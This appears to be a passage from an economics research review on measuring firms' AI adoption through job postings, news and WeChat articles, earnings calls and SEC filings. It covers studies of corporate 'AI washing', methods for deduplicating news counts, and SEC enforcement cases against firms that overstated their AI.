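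Indeed Hiring Lab measures a firm's size by its number of postings. Among the third of firms with the fewest postings, 1.3 percent were adopters in 2025, compared with 11.1 percent in the third with the most and 49.9 percent in the top 1 percent. Larger firms probably do use more AI, but the definition of an adopter would alone produce much of this pattern, because firms with more postings have more chances to mention AI. If one posting in 200 mentioned AI at every firm, a firm with three postings would have a 1.5 percent chance of being an adopter, while a firm with 200 postings would have a 63 percent chance.

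It also found that almost 90 percent of AI postings came from 1 percent of firms. One would need to know those firms' share of all job postings to judge how concentrated AI hiring is.

Among adopters, the average share of postings that mention AI rose from 25 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in late 2025, most steeply after mid-2022. Few companies can be recruiting AI specialists for 41 percent of their jobs. The average may be high partly because it seems to give each firm equal weight, so a firm whose only posting mentions AI counts as 100 percent. Much of the rest must come from mentions of AI in postings for ordinary jobs and in standard company descriptions.

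*Organizational Technology Ladders* treats mentions of generative AI in job postings as evidence of use. If an employer asks for experience with such tools or describes them as part of the job, someone at the company presumably uses them or is about to. The paper argues that postings reflect a firm's official policy, but accepts that they leave out employees who experiment on their own. It estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in the remote share of hiring in 2021–22 raised the share of postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points.

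The paper checks the measure against earnings calls and finds that industries whose executives report more generative AI use also mention it more in job postings. This supports comparisons between industries, although an industry in which AI is fashionable might mention it more in both places. The finding is weaker support for comparing firms within an industry. Firms that hire remotely may also list their software tools in more detail, which would add AI mentions without any difference in use.

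For current data, it makes sense to count two kinds of posting separately. Vacancies for people who build or adapt AI systems are still reasonable evidence that a firm is trying to develop its own AI. Vacancies for accountants or sales staff who can use a chatbot are evidence of adoption, and their number depends mostly on how many accountants and sales staff the firm needs.

### Whether a posting is harder to fake than a press statement

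Researchers who rely on job postings can argue that postings are harder to fake than an announced AI strategy. A company that advertises for a machine-learning engineer has to interview applicants and pay a high salary to the one it hires, which, on this argument, would be too expensive for a company with no real AI work.

The argument is right about hiring but not about advertising. Ng compared ten popular job sites and found that eight let employers post at least one job for free, while the other two charged $12 and $16 a day. A company can advertise an AI job, ignore every applicant and spend almost nothing. A posting is a credible sign of investment only if companies usually go on to hire someone.

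Firms that post vacancies generally do hire. Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth*, linked Danish online advertisements to employment records and found that posting a vacancy is associated with a hiring rate 4.5 percentage points higher. They later reported that Danish firms post more vacancies when their revenue rises permanently, but not when the rise is temporary. This suggests that firms treat a vacancy as a lasting commitment. A rise in AI postings may therefore reflect expected growth, which could lead to more products whether or not the firm is good at AI.

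The Austrian figures support this, since about four in five vacancies ended with a hire. However, none of this evidence is specific to AI. The average employer has little reason to advertise a false job, but a startup looking for investors has more. Ng suggests that advertising many vacancies may persuade shareholders that a company is thriving, and AI vacancies would presumably impress them most when AI is in fashion.

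A good way to identify firms that advertise AI jobs only for show is to check whether employees' résumés show an increase in AI specialists at the firm in the year or two after the postings appear. This is a better test than how long the postings stay up because, as Ng points out, an employer can always say that good candidates are hard to find.

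## What news coverage and social media posts reveal about a firm

A startup that isn't hiring posts no AI jobs, however good its AI work is. Many of the companies Wang and Wu study must often be in this position. In half of the firm-years, the company had no more than about 34 employees, and in a company that small, one or two specialists may do all the AI work for years. News reports and company articles can reveal some of the AI work that job postings miss, because a startup can release an AI product in a year when it recruits nobody.

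Wang and Wu use the Chinese Enterprise Database for news reports from more than 100 agencies. Their WeChat data label each article as original or a repost, so they could count only the originals. They write that nearly all Chinese firms use WeChat heavily for announcements and product information, so even a startup with no news coverage usually leaves some record there. But companies can delete old articles, so a collection made in 2020 may lack announcements that later proved embarrassing.

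### Three kinds of text

An article about a startup's AI can be a journalist's own work, a copy of a press release or the startup's own post. These differ in who decides to write them and how much work they take.

A news outlet runs an independent article because a journalist and an editor think the subject will interest readers. The outlet pays for the interviews and fact-checking, and the company cannot order the article. If the reporter has tried the product or talked to customers, the article is good evidence that the AI exists and does something useful.

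When a newspaper copies a press release, the company has written the text and chosen the timing, and the editor decides only whether to run it. *Reconsidering churnalism* (churnalism is journalism that recycles press releases) notes that turning a release into a news story takes little journalistic effort, while an original story takes a lot. A company's claim can therefore appear under a newspaper's name without anyone there having checked it.

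A company can publish a post without anyone else's approval. Writing one takes some of an employee's time, but language models have reduced that. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that companies increasingly used language models to write press releases after ChatGPT appeared, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) adds that the practice was slightly more common in science and technology. Wang and Wu's data end before this change, but it would affect any extension of their index to the present. Xpert.Digital reports that in April 2026 WeChat banned official accounts from using AI or scripts in place of human authors, after a flood of machine-generated articles.

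Excluding reposts stops a company from raising its score by forwarding other people's articles about AI. But an article counts as original if the company itself published the text, whether it describes a working product or just praises the industry's progress in AI.

### Which firms journalists write about

In *The (Mis)Allocation of Corporate News*, Guo, Macaulay and Song (2025) matched 385,698 articles from three American newspapers to listed companies and found that the largest 10 percent received more than 85 percent of the coverage. Greater activity does not seem to explain this, because within an industry, companies that spent more on research relative to their assets got less coverage. National newspapers write little about startups, but Wang and Wu's 100 agencies probably include outlets that write about them often.

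News coverage also depends on who a company sells to. Jonkman, Trilling and colleagues (2020), in *To Pass or Not to Pass*, studied Dutch news about 100 large companies in 2014. Companies that sell to consumers appeared in 3.3 times as many articles as otherwise similar companies that sell to businesses. On this evidence, a startup with an AI photo app would get far more coverage than one with equally good AI for inspecting welds. Companies with ten times as many employees appeared in 2.7 times as many articles. Revenue, age and being based near the national media made no significant difference. Location may matter more for startups, because reporters are less likely to have heard of them. This could affect Wang and Wu's sample, where a quarter of the startups are in Beijing.

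Firm fixed effects remove the influence of location and other permanent differences between firms, which account for about 62 percent of the variation in article counts in Guo and colleagues' data. But several things besides AI ability can change a firm's coverage over time.

Funding is probably the most important of these for a startup. A funding round is news, and a report about one will usually describe what the company does, including its AI. Coverage may also help a company raise money. Guo and colleagues found that companies, especially small ones, were more likely to issue shares and invest after they had been in the news. To separate cause from effect, they looked at strikes in the French media. Companies that issued shares during a strike invested 14 percent less over the following year than those that issued them at other times. *The role of media memorability in facilitating startups'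 access to venture capital* also concludes that distinctive coverage influences venture funding, based on 197 British startups. Wang and Wu control for funding rounds and amounts, which should remove some of this effect, but not the effect of publicity that a company seeks before a round.

Other research finds that coverage also varies with who owns a company's shares (CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022)). *Coverage bias in business news*, a study of large Finnish companies, finds that it varies with a company's financial performance and growth. The study recommends combining business news with other sources, as Wang and Wu do.

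Companies that do more public relations work also tend to get more coverage. In Jonkman and colleagues' data, a company that issued ten times as many press releases as another appeared in about 2.7 times as many articles, after allowing for size and type of business. Part of the difference must be because some companies had more to announce. But a startup that hires a publicist may gain AI mentions in a year when its engineers achieve nothing new.

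A startup may attract news coverage because of a scandal. *Limited corporate influence on social media news* (Yan and Kroon, 2025) analysed 199,273 tweets by 295 American companies and 16 news outlets, and found that topics involving controversy or negative consequences were especially likely to attract the outlets' attention.

Finally, coverage depends on what else is in the news. Suppose a company has sold translation software built on a language model since 2019, but nobody writes about it until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when editors want stories about language models. The company's count of AI news reports then jumps although its ability has hardly changed. Year effects remove only the average increase across all firms, and the translation company's increase may be several times that average while a battery maker's is zero. The victories of the program AlphaGo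 over leading Go players in 2016 and 2017 may have had a similar effect during the period Wang and Wu studied.

### How much news begins with a press release

The best-known estimate of how much news comes from public relations and other media is now old, based on 2,207 domestic news stories that five British newspapers published during two weeks of 2006. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues searched for press releases, agency reports and earlier coverage containing the same material as each story. They found that 19 percent of the stories came wholly or mainly from public relations material and 49 percent wholly or mainly from news agencies or other media. Health stories relied most on public relations, closely followed by consumer and business news, even though the sample left out business sections.

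The newspapers credited an agency for only 1 percent of the stories, but 30 percent repeated agency text almost directly, so bylines would not have revealed the copying. Agency reports also often contained public relations material, so text from a press release could appear in a newspaper whose journalists had never seen the original.

Dutch evidence suggests less copying. *Subsidizing the news?* (2018) traced the influence of 4,455 press releases from companies and campaign groups over ten years. It found that releases prompted about one in ten newspaper articles and that neither the newspapers nor the news agency routinely copied the text. It started from releases, whereas the other study started from stories, which may explain part of the difference. The Loop's *No, issuing a press release is not a good way* reports that releases by interest groups, including business organisations, seldom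 lead to coverage. All these findings are compatible, because a newspaper can ignore most of the releases it receives and still get a good part of its content from the rest.

None of this research covers Chinese startups. A small company may find it harder to get news coverage than a large one, but an outlet that does cover it has less reason to spend a reporter's time checking the story.

### One product launch

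Suppose a startup launches an AI app that reads X-rays. It issues one press release, twelve outlets publish nearly identical reports, and the company publishes five original WeChat articles about the launch. Wang and Wu's three sources include the 17 reports and articles but not the press release.

Under equal weights, 15 news reports add a third of a point to the index, as do 50 WeChat articles or 30 job postings. One report therefore adds 1/45 of a point, one article 1/150 and one posting 1/90. The launch's 12 reports and 5 articles add 12/45 + 5/150 = 0.30 points.

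| Method of counting | News reports | WeChat articles | Points added | Equivalent in AI job postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document counts | 12 | 5 | 0.30 | 27 |
| Near-identical reports count once | 1 | 5 | 0.056 | 5 |
| The launch counts once in each source | 1 | 1 | 0.029 | 2.6 |

If every document counts, including duplicates, one launch raises the startup's score as much as 27 AI job postings would. The same launch would move a company with no earlier mentions more than two-fifths of the way to the median for software firm-years. Removing duplicates can also reverse a ranking. The X-ray company drops from 12 reports to one, which puts it behind a rival with six separate news stories.

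These figures hold the scale of the index fixed. If a researcher removed duplicates for every firm, the standard deviation of the news counts would fall and each remaining report would carry more weight. If every story ran in twelve outlets, the smaller number of reports and the greater weight of each would cancel out. But copying is very uneven. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy in another outlet. Of the 12,243 groups of near-copies, 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved more than ten. The groups in the full collection must be larger, because the sample contained only 28 percent of it.

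To find copies, Metales and colleagues split the opening of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. They then estimated this ratio for pairs of articles:

similarity = sequences that both articles contain ÷ sequences that at least one of them contains

Two articles counted as near-copies if their ratio was at least 0.6. For example, two articles with 300 sequences each, 240 of them in common, have a ratio of 240/360, or 0.67. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and only 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, caused by standard text such as login pages. A researcher would have to adapt the method for Chinese, for example by using sequences of characters.

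The method caught 92 percent of reprints with typical newspaper edits but missed all 200 test articles after language models reworded them. Rewording an article used to take a journalist some time and now takes seconds, so this kind of filter will probably miss more copies in recent news than in news from Wang and Wu's period. The main text of their article doesn't describe any step for removing duplicate news reports.

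Counting events instead of articles avoids much of the problem. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) describes a system that automatically links near-copies of an article to the events in the original. It also groups similar articles so that human reviewers can recognise separately written ones about the same protest. The same approach would suit product launches. If three journalists test the startup's X-ray app independently, their reports are better evidence that it works than one report, but they still cover only one AI product.

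### Negative and passing mentions

If a newspaper reports that the app missed several tumours, the startup's score rises because the summary contains "AI". It rises by the same amount as it would for a report that the app had passed a clinical trial.

Bad news is common in company coverage. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone in Jonkman and colleagues' data was −0.25, and heavier coverage tended to be more negative (a correlation of −0.59). But removing negative articles would be a poor way to improve a measure of AI capability. A complaint that a company's face recognition is too intrusive is negative, but it suggests that the technology works. A cheerful article about a startup's plans for AI may be no evidence of ability. Guo and colleagues found that tone made practically no difference to the association between coverage and later investment. This gives some support for using plain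 counts of coverage to predict investment, but investors may respond to publicity whether or not a company's AI works.

Many articles also name a company only in passing. Jonkman and colleagues counted an article once for every company it named, so their 29,516 articles produced 44,718 article-company pairs. Wang and Wu search only summaries for AI keywords, which should exclude many passing mentions of AI. However, this method still includes summaries that focus on someone else's use of AI. For example, a report that AI may soon put a startup out of business would count as evidence of the startup's AI capability.

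A researcher can reduce both errors by asking whether each document describes the firm being studied developing or using AI, and whether that AI works. A language model could answer these questions for a large collection, once the researcher has checked its answers against human readers' answers on a sample.

### How company posts relate to real activity

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Guo and colleagues found that companies did not invest more after other Twitter users mentioned their accounts more often, unlike with newspaper coverage. A company's own announcements may contain more information than other people's posts, and Wang and Wu's comparison with patents suggests that they contain some. However, a company can exaggerate its AI more freely on WeChat than in an annual report, where false statements carry more legal risk.

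There is somewhat better evidence that posts and news coverage do not merely repeat the same publicity. Yan and Kroon tested whether topics that companies tweeted about received more attention from news outlets the next day, and found that they received slightly less. After accounting for how newsworthy a topic was, they found that the companies' attention to it made no meaningful difference. This is mildly reassuring for an index that combines the two sources, but the study looked at broad topics at large American companies. A single launch can still produce both posts and news reports, as in the X-ray example.

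### Deployments that hiring data miss

Wang and Wu's examples of AI use show why these sources are useful. They cite a news report that Genki Forest, a Chinese drinks company, used AI to analyse social media data, learned that young people were worried about sugar, and launched a successful sugar-free sparkling water. They also cite Airbnb's design site for the company's use of AI to turn hand-drawn sketches into computer code. Job postings might have shown that these companies wanted data analysts or engineers, but probably not what the new employees built or whether anyone used it.

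The advantage of news coverage and social media posts over job postings is greater now that a company can buy AI without hiring anyone to build it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates adoption at listed companies from their first use of OpenAI's enterprise service, but few researchers have access to such usage records. If the company or its supplier announces the contract, a news report or post gives outsiders an approximate adoption date, and sometimes the number of employees who will use the service and what they will use it for.

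These details are more useful than a count of the documents that contain them. A researcher could record each AI system once, with the date it came into use and the source of the claim, and add later articles to the same entry. The X-ray app would then be one system with a launch date, and the report about missed tumours would be evidence of how well the app works.

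## Whether firms that talk about AI also invest in it

The best evidence on whether companies' statements about AI match their investment comes from listed companies. Researchers can compare what managers say in quarterly earnings calls and annual reports with the company's patents, spending and employees' résumés. This research leaves out startups like the ones Wang and Wu study, but it is the closest available test of an assumption behind their index, that companies that say more about AI are also better at it.

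### Earnings calls that resemble research papers

A keyword count gives a vague boast the same weight as a technical explanation. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, tried to tell them apart by measuring how closely a company's earnings calls resemble computer science research. Soto collected the calls of 4,589 listed companies and the abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers from each year since 2001. A language model turned each text into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The resulting score is the AIR Index, named after AI research and development:

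AIR Index of a call = average cosine similarity between each response in the call and the average abstract of the past three years

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. One of the highest-scoring responses comes from Cerence, which makes AI software for cars. In that 2023 response, the company talked about the transformer architecture behind large language models. The abstracts change every year, so the index follows the field's vocabulary without anyone updating a list.

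Soto also counted the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in each call, to check that the index was not just measuring hype. The count had no clear association with share returns or market value. An AIR Index one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra share return of 0.24 percent over one day, which faded within about two months, and with capital spending that grew about 1 percent faster for roughly a year. Soto found no effect of the index on employment or sales per employee, even three years later.

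This is only indirect evidence that the AIR Index detects AI work, because capital spending also includes trucks and warehouses. The link with capital spending was, if anything, stronger in 2004–2015 (1.5 percent), when few companies were doing much with AI. Soto concludes that generative AI is the latest form of a longer process of innovation. Alternatively, the index may respond to technical talk of any kind.

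Averaging over the whole call makes this more likely. Suppose a retailer gives one detailed answer about its AI, with a similarity of 0.6, and 19 answers about sales, each with a similarity of 0.05. Its index is the average, about 0.08. Now suppose a maker of laboratory instruments never mentions AI, but all 20 of its answers sound mildly technical and have a similarity of 0.15. Its index is 0.15, almost twice the retailer's.

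### Annual reports scored from 1 to 5

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how deeply large companies have built AI into their business. They used annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in them. They extracted every paragraph that contained an AI keyword and used the language model GPT-5-mini to score each company's paragraphs for each year on a five-point scale. This gave 4,463 scores for 510 companies from 2016 to 2025.

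| Score | Meaning | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of current use; any mention of AI concerns risks, competitors or the future | Everest, an insurer, expects new rules on technologies such as AI to raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains its staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
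| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | FedEx expects AI to make it more efficient and is testing robots that sort parcels |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank content, help advertisers and develop its products |

In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. The combined share was 5 percent in 2022. About two-thirds of the companies with these scores were in the technology sector.

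The scale avoids one common error. A keyword search would count Everest's paragraph as an AI mention, but the scale gives it the lowest score. The difference between 3 and 4 is less convincing. FedEx scores higher than Fiserv because it writes about efficiency, even though part of its paragraph is about tests and Fiserv states that it currently uses AI in several ways. A company could therefore move from 3 to 4 by describing the same system in financial terms. Most banks score 3, so the 21 percent figure also leaves out many companies that report using AI.

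Industries with higher average scores also report more AI use in the Census Bureau's survey (a correlation of 0.76) and buy more AI services, according to Ramp's payment data (0.87 in 2025). These correlations compare industries, so the scores of individual companies within an industry could still be wrong. Yu and colleagues also checked some scores by hand and found them largely in line with common expectations. Since 2023, for example, the seven largest technology companies except Apple have all scored 5. This check is weaker evidence, because common expectations come partly from publicity, which the measure is meant to discount.

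### Talk and hiring at 721 American companies

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what companies say about AI with whom they employ. The study covers 721 listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which mentioned AI in at least one earnings call. It defines "talk" and "walk" as follows:

talk = AI keywords in management's presentation, weighted by how closely each relates to AI ÷ all words × 100

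walk = current AI positions on employees' résumés ÷ all positions in the previous quarter × 100

Each year, Li derived a new set of keywords from the calls, then had ChatGPT read the passages that contained them. A passage counted as talk only if it was about current, in-house AI investment that required AI skills from employees. This excluded risk warnings, plans and software bought from suppliers. After this filtering, talk was zero in more than three-quarters of the company-quarters. At the median company, AI positions made up 0.04 percent of all positions.

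Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff. Li's estimates add up to a walk score 0.67 standard deviations higher, or a share of AI positions about 0.8 percentage points higher, for a company whose talk was one standard deviation higher in each of the previous eight quarters. But when Li compared each company only with itself over time, the sum fell to 0.002. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect, since none of the eight quarterly coefficients has a 95 percent confidence interval that extends above 0.015. An increase in a company's talk about AI therefore gives practically no indication that it will hire more AI staff over the next two years.

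In Li's earlier data, up to about 2019, talk about AI did predict later hiring within the same company, with coefficients that add up to 0.33. In the later data they add up to only 0.05, and none is clearly different from zero. The early estimate covers a short period, because the calls begin in 2016 and each observation needs eight earlier quarters of talk. Still, it suggests that talk may have been more informative in the years Wang and Wu study than it is now.

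When a company talks about its current AI investment, a lack of later hiring is weak evidence that it exaggerated. A company that built an AI team in 2017 can describe it honestly every quarter without needing to hire more people. Li's 2026 conference poster *AI Washing*, a later version of the study, addresses this by counting only plans for future in-house AI as talk. Past talk still did not predict AI staffing within a company. Li also identified 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. The poster does not give the number of plans that led to hiring, so the failure rate is unknown.

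Evidence about motives strengthens the case for deliberate exaggeration. Li compared companies whose chief executives gain the most from a rising share price with those whose chief executives gain the least. After ChatGPT's release, talk rose by 0.88 standard deviations more in the first group, while walk rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04. The two groups had followed similar paths before the release. The poster also reports that companies talked much more about AI in calls held within a week before they sold new shares, again without more AI hiring. Honest plans that failed would not explain why talk increases when a high share price is most valuable.

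Of the two scores, only walk predicts AI patents. A walk score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly a quarter more AI patents the following quarter, while the same increase in talk was associated with about 3 percent fewer. This supports using résumés to measure work on new technology. The result is less informative about companies that use AI without inventing any. Patents and résumés also partly reflect the same people.

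Li and Soto found almost the same immediate effect on share prices, but Soto interprets it as a sign that investors value substance, while Li interprets it as a reward for rhetoric. In Li's data, one standard deviation more talk about AI was associated with an extra return of 0.25 percent over the three days around the call. Li's longer-term results support the rhetoric interpretation, at least for companies with no AI staff in the following year. For those companies, talk about AI was associated with returns about 1 percent lower after 360 days.

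### More reports of use, but a smaller share

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines how the content of companies' statements about AI changed after 2022. It uses 33,064 annual, quarterly and other reports filed from 2017 to 2025 by companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A keyword search found 26,279 usable passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as operational only if it described a particular AI technology that the company was already using for a particular purpose, not one it planned to build. For example, "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify.

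| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% |
| Planned share | 7.04% | 5.97% |
| General or uncertain share | 66.36% | 80.58% |

The number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the number that reported actual use rose only 3.3-fold. Counting AI mentions would therefore have overstated the growth in reported use by nearly a factor of two. Companies reported use more often, but their other statements about AI increased even faster. Karasan calls this dilution, as opposed to displacement, in which reports of use would have become rarer as vaguer statements replaced them.

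In these filings, reported use of AI rose about a year later than general discussion of it, which matters for anyone who uses mentions to date adoption. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while operational passages stayed at about 9. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025.

The fall in the operational share is fairly well established. Karasan finds a fall of 13.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 5.7 to 21.1) after holding the mix of sectors and filing types constant. The fall also appears in annual reports alone, and it barely changes when Karasan excludes keywords specific to generative AI, such as "large language model".

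The exact levels are less certain. The small language model Karasan used to classify the passages found only 57 percent of the operational ones. A human annotator's labels for 1,000 passages made it possible to correct the totals, but the confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in those labels. Counting passages is also different from counting deployments, since one company may describe the same system in every report.

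### Rhetoric, investment and share prices in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, made a similar comparison for about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They left out financial and information technology companies. Their measure of rhetoric includes the pictures in reports and investor presentations as well as the words:

rhetoric = frequency of AI keywords × (1 + exaggeration score)

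The exaggeration score comes from a model that reads both images and text. The score is near 0 if a chart shows specific details, such as a system's accuracy, that match the text, and near 1 if grand claims appear beside a stock image. On 500 documents, the model's scores agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation of 0.81).

Wen and Guo call the result a "washing risk score", but it depends mostly on keyword frequency, because the exaggeration score can at most double it. A company with a keyword frequency of 3 and no exaggeration scores 3, while one with a frequency of 1 and the maximum exaggeration scores 2. An honest company that writes a lot about its AI can therefore appear riskier than one that exaggerates.

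A bigger problem is that none of the measures in the investment index, as Wen and Guo define them, is limited to AI. The index is the first principal component of three measures: the proportion of new patents that are invention patents, growth in software, data and related intangible assets relative to revenue, and the share of pay that goes to technical research staff. A drug maker that hires chemists and patents new molecules could score highly without any AI, while a retailer with a small, excellent AI team could score low.

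With that index, they found the same pattern as Li. Companies with more AI rhetoric invested more, but an increase in a company's own rhetoric did not predict an increase in its investment over the next four quarters. Among companies that found it hard to raise outside finance, more rhetoric was followed by slightly less investment. These results are weaker evidence than Li's, because even a truthful announcement of an AI project might not visibly change a company's total research spending.

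Wen and Guo classify 12.4 percent of company-quarters as AI washing, meaning that rhetoric was in the top 30 percent of the industry and investment over the following year was in the bottom half. This figure is not a reliable measure of how common the practice is, because much of it would arise by chance. If rhetoric and investment were unrelated, about half of the top 30 percent would fall in the bottom half for investment, or 15 percent of all company-quarters. The actual figure is lower, so companies with a lot of AI rhetoric were somewhat less likely than others to be low investors.

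AI rhetoric one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra return of about 1.2 percent in the days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, that gain had disappeared overall, and at companies classified as washing, each standard deviation of rhetoric was associated with returns about 7 percent lower. Wen and Guo interpret this as investors discovering the truth. But the classification uses investment in the four quarters after the statement, a period that includes the 180 days. A company that loses a major customer during that time may cut its research budget and see its share price fall, even if its statement about AI was sincere.

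Two other results are harder to explain without some opportunism. Companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it before 2022 talked about it more after ChatGPT's release and invested less, relative to others in their industry. Ordinary fluctuation would have brought both measures back towards the average. Wen and Guo also report that the companies they classify as AI washers had earlier written unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse, with no sign of real business in either.

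### Exaggeration, failed plans and warnings

Li, like Wen and Guo, compared what companies say about AI with what they do. Karasan compared only different kinds of statement, so the fall in the operational share is not in itself evidence of exaggeration. If a retailer makes four statements to investors and each contains the keyword "AI", they count as four AI mentions.

| Statement | The facts | Karasan's category | Talk in Li's 2025 study | Talk in Li's 2026 poster |
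|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our engineers are expanding the AI system that sets our prices | There is no such system | Operational | Yes | No |
| Our engineers will build an AI system to manage stock | The retailer cancels the project after six months | Planned | No | Yes |
| Competitors' use of AI could cost us customers | A reasonable warning | General | No | No |
| We use a supplier's AI service to answer customers | True | Operational | No | No |

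Only the claim about prices is an exaggeration, and Karasan's method would count it as a report of actual use, because the method classifies what a company states without checking whether it is true. The cancelled stock system would count as talk without hiring in Li's poster, though managers may have believed in the project and dropped it when it proved too expensive. Li's evidence on executive pay and share sales suggests that some such cases are not innocent, but it does not show which ones.

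A warning about competitors describes no AI activity by the retailer, so it can't exaggerate any. If every company added three such warnings to its annual report, the operational share in Karasan's data would fall sharply even though no company had become less honest. Companies have good reasons to add them, since investors want to know about new risks and the law requires companies to disclose important ones. The warnings would raise an index of AI mentions, much as the Ontario disclosure law did when it filled job postings with notices about AI in hiring.

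The retailer that uses a supplier's AI service poses the opposite problem. It truthfully says it uses AI, but its employees' résumés contain no AI positions. Li avoids counting this as a gap by excluding statements about outsourced AI from the measure of talk. A study that compared all of a company's AI statements with its AI staff would wrongly classify the retailer as an AI washer.

Li, like Wen and Guo, finds that statements about AI contain some information about which companies invest more, but in recent data little about when a given company increases its investment. This is the most useful finding for an index of AI capability, because regressions with firm fixed effects rely on those changes over time.

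### Firms that understate their AI

Some companies have reasons to understate their use of AI. A trading firm that describes its models helps competitors copy them, which is why the secret user in the first section says nothing. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls this "AI hushing" and examines whether competition leads to more of it or to more AI washing.

A company whose competitors are pulling ahead in technology may exaggerate its AI capability to reassure investors, or it may hide that capability to protect its remaining advantage. Ju uses Microsoft as an example of how disclosure can help competitors. In 2021, Microsoft disclosed that it was adding OpenAI's GPT-3 model to its cloud services, which showed competitors what it was planning and encouraged Google to speed up its own work on language models.

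Ju ranked each company against its competitors each year, from the lowest tenth to the highest, and subtracted one rank from the other:

gap = rank for AI disclosure − rank for AI staff

The disclosure rank comes from passages about past and current investment in the business section of the annual report, and the staff rank comes from LinkedIn profiles. Both ranks count up from the lowest, so a company that ranks ninth for disclosure and fourth for staff has a gap of 5, a sign of washing. If the ranks were reversed, the gap would be −5, a sign of hushing. The measure is relative, so if every company in an industry exaggerated equally, all the gaps would be zero.

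Competitive pressure is the logarithm of one plus this ratio:

competitors' recent research spending, weighted by how similar their markets are ÷ the company's own recent research spending

Across 26,333 company-years from 2011 to 2023, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitive pressure raised the gap between AI disclosure and AI investment by 0.78 ranks, or 15 percent of the gap's standard deviation. Companies under pressure invested more in AI, but their disclosure increased by more than their investment, so on balance competition led to AI washing. The effect was stronger among companies that invested the most or the least in AI than among those in between.

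One objection is that a company can come under more "pressure" by cutting its own research, which could also reduce its AI staff and widen the gap. Ju therefore used research tax credits in other US states as an instrumental variable. These credits lead competitors to spend more without directly changing the company's own research budget, and the result held.

But competition has only a modest effect, and understatement is not rare. The average gap in Ju's main sample was −0.9, so on average companies ranked slightly lower for what they wrote about AI in annual reports than for the AI staff they had. When Ju used earnings calls instead, the average was 0.5. Managers may be more careful in a legal filing than in a presentation, although many tied ranks could also shift these averages. If the difference is real, companies probably exaggerate more on social media.

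Ju also checked the measure against investors' lawsuits over alleged AI washing. Among companies with positive gaps, the lawsuits were concentrated in the 20% with the largest gaps. This suggests that large gaps are somewhat related to misleading statements, although investors may be more likely to sue companies that talk a lot about AI.

### Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission

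Unlike researchers, regulators can demand internal documents, so their cases offer some of the clearest evidence of whether a firm's claims about AI were true. In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not.

The SEC alleged that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had not developed the AI they promised (Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update*, 2024). Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (Fortune, 2024). According to NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers, Delphia made false statements about its AI in regulatory filings, in a press release and on its website from 2019 to 2023. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor"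 and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000 (WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers*, 2024).

Presto Automation sold a working product, Presto Voice, which uses speech recognition to take orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that Presto had made misleading statements about critical aspects of the product in its filings and in public. *SEC Enforcement Announces First "AI Washing" Case Against a Public Company* (2025) reports that between November 2021 and May 2023, Presto failed to disclose that another company had for a time owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit then in use. Presto settled without paying a penalty (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled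 Investors On AI Product*).

The Presto case shows why AI adoption and AI capability need separate measures. Presto Voice did use AI to take restaurant customers' orders, so a news report saying so would have been accurate. But the report would have been poor evidence that Presto could build speech recognition itself.

An SEC case from August 2026 involves GenesisAI, a startup formerly based in Miami that promoted an online marketplace for AI products and raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors between 2019 and 2024. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company and its founder projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, valued the business at more than $200 million, and claimed to have up to 25 partnerships and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleges that the marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially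 viable. It also alleges that the valuations were the founder's subjective estimates, that the partnerships were not enforceable, and that no waiting list existed.

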